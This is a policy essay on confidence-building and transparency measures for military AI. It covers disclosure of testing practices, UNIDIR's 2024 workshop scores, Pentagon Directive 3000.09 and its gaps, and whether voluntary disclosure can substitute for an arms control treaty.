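Even an honest rule about returning fire leaves gaps. It would not cover a seizure without shots, such as China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016. Two ships that both obey the rule could also fight each other. If A's ship mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots, B's autonomous ship shoots back. B would therefore want to know how A tested the software that recognises an attack, so openness about testing is still necessary even with rules of behaviour.

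### Public statements and private talks

A could make these announcements to the world or only to B's navy. Horowitz and Scharre see advantages in direct talks between militaries, because a government can address one audience without worrying how voters will hear it, it has less need to look tough, and the other side can ask questions. A should announce the patrol area publicly, because fishing crews and other navies also need to know it, but could discuss warning shots in private. Private talks are hardest to arrange when distrust is high, which is also when they would help most, and citizens learn nothing from them.

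Public statements can also change how a government behaves at home, because officials who want more testing can cite them in arguments with colleagues who want to move faster. Such statements may also put pressure on other states to make the same commitment. At the March 2021 event, Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR favoured public declarations on human control of nuclear weapons for this reason. But a government that proclaims ethical principles and then uses AI without regard for civilian casualties damages its own credibility and may weaken those principles for everyone.

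Academics and former officials can explore these questions with less at stake, because they can't commit their governments to anything. After nearly two years of such talks, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe agreed on the 22 practices in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). One is that states "should publicly release aspects of their processes and approaches" to testing military AI. This goes further than Horowitz and Scharre, who only offered the idea for study. It shows that some Chinese experts find the idea acceptable, though Beijing might not, and "aspects" could cover almost any disclosure. The experts also asked governments to consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" involving military AI, which would presumably include the Minab strike if AI contributed to it.

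### Scharre on speed and secrecy

Scharre has long argued that armies can lose by adopting AI too slowly as well as too quickly. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), covered autonomous weapons such as drones. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that there was no true AI arms race, but warned that military AI could make war faster and harder to control, and that believing in a race was also a risk.

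He was blunter at the CNAS event that March, where he described the message from senior Pentagon leaders as "jam your foot on the accelerator", with testing left to be worked out later (CNAS, *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, 2021). He thought the department's engineers probably understood the problem better than that message suggested. Toner asked why the United States did not openly admit that machine learning was far from ready for the battlefield. Horowitz replied that officials understood the limits better than outsiders believed, and that the country would lose nothing by being clear about the limits of its testing.

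Scharre had also been meeting Chinese military experts in unofficial talks. In the closing discussion in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), he reported that they discussed the technology's risks much as Americans did. He said they put less weight on law and ethics but were "deeply concerned about retaining human control". He added that people in China knew far more about American thinking than Americans knew about Chinese thinking. If so, Washington could learn much more from a Chinese document on procedure than Beijing would from another American one.

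Scharre and his CNAS colleague Megan Lamberth argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but limits on specific uses may be possible. His second book, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), gave more attention to the danger of delay. In a passage that TIME quotes, he warned that the United States might lose its military lead in AI to China if it moved slowly.

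By March 2026, AI was helping to select targets in Iran. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre wrote that the Pentagon's new AI strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and that the processes for making sure AI works "will need to catch up". He blamed bureaucracy, slow procurement and military culture for holding back adoption, not ethical policies. He also recalled that the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and that after the second, the US military in effect stopped using it for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. An excerpt from his later op-ed, WWSG's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare*, makes the same point that soldiers will not use technology they do not trust.

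This argument supports testing more than it supports publishing anything about the tests. Secret trials can satisfy soldiers who need to trust a weapon, provided they learn the results. In 2021 the reason for openness was a rival's fear, which secret trials do nothing to calm. In his March article, Scharre does not discuss that reason or ask the Pentagon to publish its methods. A text on the Brazilian site Ubirata Online, apparently a longer version of the op-ed, does call on nations to share best practices so that humans remain in control of warfare, but it says the American military should first work out how to use AI effectively.

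### The state of American testing

The Pentagon's own methods for testing AI are unfinished. *Safe and Effective* (2025), by CNAS researcher Josh Wallin, recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, since users and testers may not otherwise know it is there. It also finds that the department needs to turn principles such as "equitability" into measures that testers can assess, and to give its testers and contractors common simulation tools. Companies, engineers and testers would share these disclosures within the defence system, not with the public, but without them a military would have little reliable information to publish.

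At the report's launch, Wallin illustrated why the type of test matters with a program that a Pentagon research agency had built for aerial dogfights. It easily beat a human pilot in simulation, but when engineers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off, often because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers. A military's statement that a system had passed its tests would therefore mean little unless the military also specified whether they took place in a simulator or in the air. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the same audience that the department "is not well postured yet" to test AI, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reported. He said that updates may arrive within hours or days, and that in wartime it may be impossible to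 send each one back to a central test site.

The United States already does some of what Horowitz and Scharre described. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which gives guidance on testing AI during development, is public. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which evaluates weapons under realistic conditions, still publishes the yearly summary that the law requires, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

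In May 2025, however, the department ordered a reorganisation of the office to make it more agile and less bureaucratic, according to Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*. A commentary in War on the Rocks discusses the change under the heading "Trimming the Testers". GAO, which audits for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its test policies to support its own plans for faster delivery. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* found no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

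American policy has become somewhat more open about how testers should work, but it remains less open about results. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* describes "minimal transparency" about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are. Outsiders therefore still cannot tell how well particular systems performed or whether the testers had enough time and staff to follow the guidance.

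## UNIDIR: which disclosures states say they would accept

SIPRI's compendium showed what nine Western governments would reveal about their legal reviews, and the CNAS list came from two American experts. UNIDIR asked diplomats from every region of the world how acceptable they found each measure on its own list.

### The May 2024 workshop

At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR invited delegates from selected UN member states to a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Its researcher Ioana Puscas (2024) published the results that July in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The delegates considered ten measures, most with two options for carrying them out, for a total of 16 options. They scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on acceptability, which covered both political acceptance and feasibility, and on impact, which covered how much good the option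 would do. UNIDIR offered the list as "food for thought" and did not endorse it.

These are the average scores for the six options closest to the proposals of SIPRI and CNAS:

| Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share best practices and lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
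| Fund training for people who review weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Publish how legal reviews are done | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The most acceptable option is for states without an AI strategy to promise to write one, which would disclose almost nothing. Puscas suggests that it scored well because many states still lack a strategy and the promise is easy to make. Of the options in the table that would release information about how AI works in practice, sharing test practices scored highest. But it is voluntary, and the list covered AI in international security generally, so a state might satisfy it with a few lessons from civilian projects.

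Talks between militaries scored well for both impact and acceptability. They would let officers explain their doctrine to each other, but the public would not hear the explanations. Agreeing on high-risk areas and principles for them, possibly including uses of AI to avoid, had the highest impact score on the list, 3.6. Its acceptability score was lower, 3.2, perhaps because it implies a political commitment.

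The low score for a UN expert group matters for disclosure because if no institution collects and compares what states publish about their test practices, readers will struggle to tell which states have published nothing. A proposed new international forum on AI safety also scored low on acceptability, at 2.8. Puscas warns against reading this as hostility to the subject. Small delegations cannot staff another set of meetings, and some states fear duplicating existing talks.

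UNIDIR calls the results illustrative and says that a larger group might have answered differently. It did not name the participating states or say how many there were. The differences between scores are small. If 20 delegates voted, about six could close a gap of 0.3 by changing their scores by one point each. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a score of 3.0 may mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 2 and half chose 4. A diplomat who finds a disclosure acceptable does not necessarily speak for the defence ministry that holds the information.

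The scores are two and a half years old. Since then, UNIDIR has published a road map on military AI (July 2025) and held consultations for the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI. The war in Iran has also made the subject more sensitive, so the same delegates might answer differently today.

The list of 16 options also left out the disclosures that would have helped most after Minab, namely error rates and the findings of investigations. Some participants suggested cooperation on reporting incidents, or a way to signal that a system was behaving unexpectedly, but UNIDIR did not ask delegates to score either idea as a separate measure.

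### Reviewing weapons and helping others to review them

Under the option on publishing legal reviews, states would describe their methods, the steps of a review and the departments involved, but keep everything sensitive secret. Boulanin had proposed much the same in 2015. Yet this mild option tied with a code of conduct for autonomous weapons for third-lowest acceptability among the 16 options, ahead of only the two new international bodies.

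Funding or sponsoring training for reviewers scored 0.3 higher for acceptability and 0.1 higher for impact. Puscas infers that states may want to help others build the capacity for weapons reviews while being "less inclined to share information over their own processes".

Secrecy is a plausible explanation, but it is also possible that many states have no weapons review procedure to publish. SIPRI found that few states are known to review their weapons at all. A government without a procedure may not want to admit it, but it could benefit from training that someone else pays for. If that explains the gap, training would have to come before more states could publish their procedures.

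Training also involves some disclosure. An instructor who teaches foreign lawyers to review an AI-enabled weapon has to explain what to ask the manufacturer and which test results to demand, probably using examples from their own country. The students learn more than they would from a public summary, and the host chooses who attends. Puscas notes that a state could both publish information on its reviews and help other states set up their own. The public would benefit only from the published information.

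### What a published policy contains: Directive 3000.09

Many governments have published defence strategies for AI in recent years. Puscas sees these as an early form of confidence-building, because they commit a state to principles such as safety and testing. But she says they do not by themselves build trust between adversaries or explain how a state would handle an incident.

The American policy on autonomous weapons is more detailed than a statement of principles. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the publicly available revision of Directive 3000.09, distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a missile that an operator sends to find and attack any tank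 of a certain model would be autonomous.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they look for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and a completed legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon whose algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially must go through both stages again.

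The directive also discloses the exceptions to its senior review. Some defensive weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

The directive tells readers who is responsible and what they are supposed to check, but not how strict they are. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without giving a level. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so such thresholds should exist, but the directive doesn't include them. These thresholds would be close to the acceptable error rates that SIPRI wants states to publish.

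It also does not name any weapon that has passed or failed review, or require the department to report how many reviews or waivers there have been. Reporters asked the Pentagon about the reviews for months after the 2023 revision, but it would not comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A yearly count of reviews and waivers, similar to the count that would be useful for legal reviews, would show Congress and the public whether the exception for urgent need had become routine.

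Another gap is that the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so its senior reviews probably do not cover decision-support software like Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition to software that commands weapons, because the decision to strike is shifting to that software. But the proposed definition still covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it might exclude a program that recommends a target and leaves the order to an officer.

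The text may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, CSIS reports. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* covered the resulting argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in strikes. Tan wrote in July that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Congress may also intervene, since a Senate committee has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

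A yearly review could make the policy more useful as a disclosure. If the Pentagon publishes each version, other governments can check whether it has dropped a safeguard or widened an exception. They would also learn that a promise in the directive may last only a year.

### Lessons from biological weapons and space

UNIDIR held an internal workshop with its specialists in other fields to learn how such disclosures fare over time. The results are expert judgments without figures, but they agree with SIPRI's findings on reporting about arms and military spending.

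The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, so its members exchange forms. The forms cover laboratories, defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. Few states submit them, and those that do are inconsistent. Some states lack trained staff, but Puscas reports that unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem.

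The forms that states do submit can be wrong. A state may declare no major changes although its biotechnology industry has advanced greatly, or contradict what is publicly known about its activities. Often the cause may be innocent, such as a rushed official or two agencies that failed to coordinate. Readers abroad cannot easily tell a mistake from a lie, so a form meant to remove suspicion may create it. It has also been hard to keep the questions up to date with the science.

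Military AI would probably have all of these problems, and the last one would be worse. A declaration about a laboratory may stay accurate for years, but a description of how a system works can go out of date with the next software update. A description of how a ministry tests each update would stay accurate for longer, which is a practical reason to ask for procedures before details of particular systems.

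States could not agree on how much they could reveal about their activities in outer space without harming national security. They negotiated for a long time over how to carry out the measures, and progress stalled. Satellite companies, which had investments to protect, began to work out best practices among themselves. Defence contractors could likewise agree on a common format for reporting tests, but they have less reason to publish bad results than satellite operators have to warn each other of a collision.

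The record includes some encouraging examples. In the nuclear field, governments reacted sternly when a state abruptly ended decades of voluntary reporting, so a voluntary practice can become an expected one. States also rely heavily on each other's self-reporting in cybersecurity, which, like military AI, is hard to observe from outside.

### A test for promises

The space talks did produce a useful test for promises. In 2013, a group of government experts that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2010 agreed on a report that lists five questions about any measure: who, what, why, when and how. The experts apply each question first to carrying out the measure and then to confirming that the state has done so. Puscas reproduces the test in her study but does not apply it to the options the delegates scored.

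Suppose a defence ministry promises to publish its practices for testing target-recognition software.

- **Who?** The ministry's test office can write the document. Anyone can confirm that it exists, but only someone with access to secret records, such as a state auditor, can confirm that the testers follow it.
- **What?** "Best practices and lessons learned", the wording that delegates scored, is too vague to check. The ministry could instead promise to list the kinds of test that every system must pass and the office that approves the results. The auditor would then look for a record of each test.
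- **Why?** The document should help other states to test better and reassure them that the ministry tests at all. Confirmation matters mainly for the reassurance.
- **When?** If the ministry published a notice after every update, an enemy would learn when the software had changed. A fixed yearly date avoids this. The auditor's check could follow a few months later.
- **How?** The ministry can put the document on its website. The auditor can draw a random sample of systems, compare their test records with the published list and report only how many fell short.

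Such a sample can be small. If the ministry fielded 40 systems in a year and skipped a required test on eight of them, an auditor who checked ten at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the eight. The published result need not name any system or reveal how well it performed.

The promise is therefore easy to keep but hard to confirm without an auditor. A rival government may not trust another state's auditor and is unlikely to get access to the records itself. Citizens and allies have more reason to accept the auditor's findings, especially if the auditor has criticised the ministry before.

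### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Many governments worry that voluntary measures will take the place of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. In the UN talks in Geneva, ten states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, stressed in 2022 that confidence-building must not replace binding law. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, made the same point. Pakistan argued that such measures make sense only as a complement to legal rules.

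Puscas thinks some governments may hesitate to support a code of conduct, even if they consider it useful, because doing so could weaken their demand for a treaty. A state with this concern may oppose a disclosure that would reveal none of its secrets.

Britain replied in 2023 that voluntary measures do not rule out a treaty and that states would still need them to put one into practice. A treaty that required human control, for example, would work better if its members already published who approves a weapon and what they check. The UN Secretary-General's 2018 disarmament agenda also describes voluntary measures as a possible starting point for binding ones.

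A state can consistently publish its policies and support a treaty, but the objectors worry that governments opposed to a treaty could cite the published policies as proof that nobody needs one. UNIDIR's study has no evidence on whether this happens. A state that wants a treaty could reduce the risk by repeating its support for binding rules each time it publishes something.

In UNIDIR's framing paper for the project, Puscas (2022) wrote that voluntary measures cannot replace arms control treaties. She also listed the usual problems with voluntary measures, including selective implementation, deception and reversals after a change in domestic politics. A treaty would not remove these problems, as the poor record of legal weapon reviews shows, but it would give other states a legal basis for complaint.

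Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, objects that voluntary transparency reveals only a limited amount. Directive 3000.09 supports her view, because the Pentagon chose to publish the rules but withhold the thresholds and review outcomes, which would show whether the rules have any effect.

But outsiders can find gaps even in a selective disclosure. Because the directive is public, CSIS could point out that the definition in it neglects targeting software, and Tan could argue over its terms when the Pentagon was due to revise them. Outsiders cannot criticise the reviews in the same way because the Pentagon does not discuss them.
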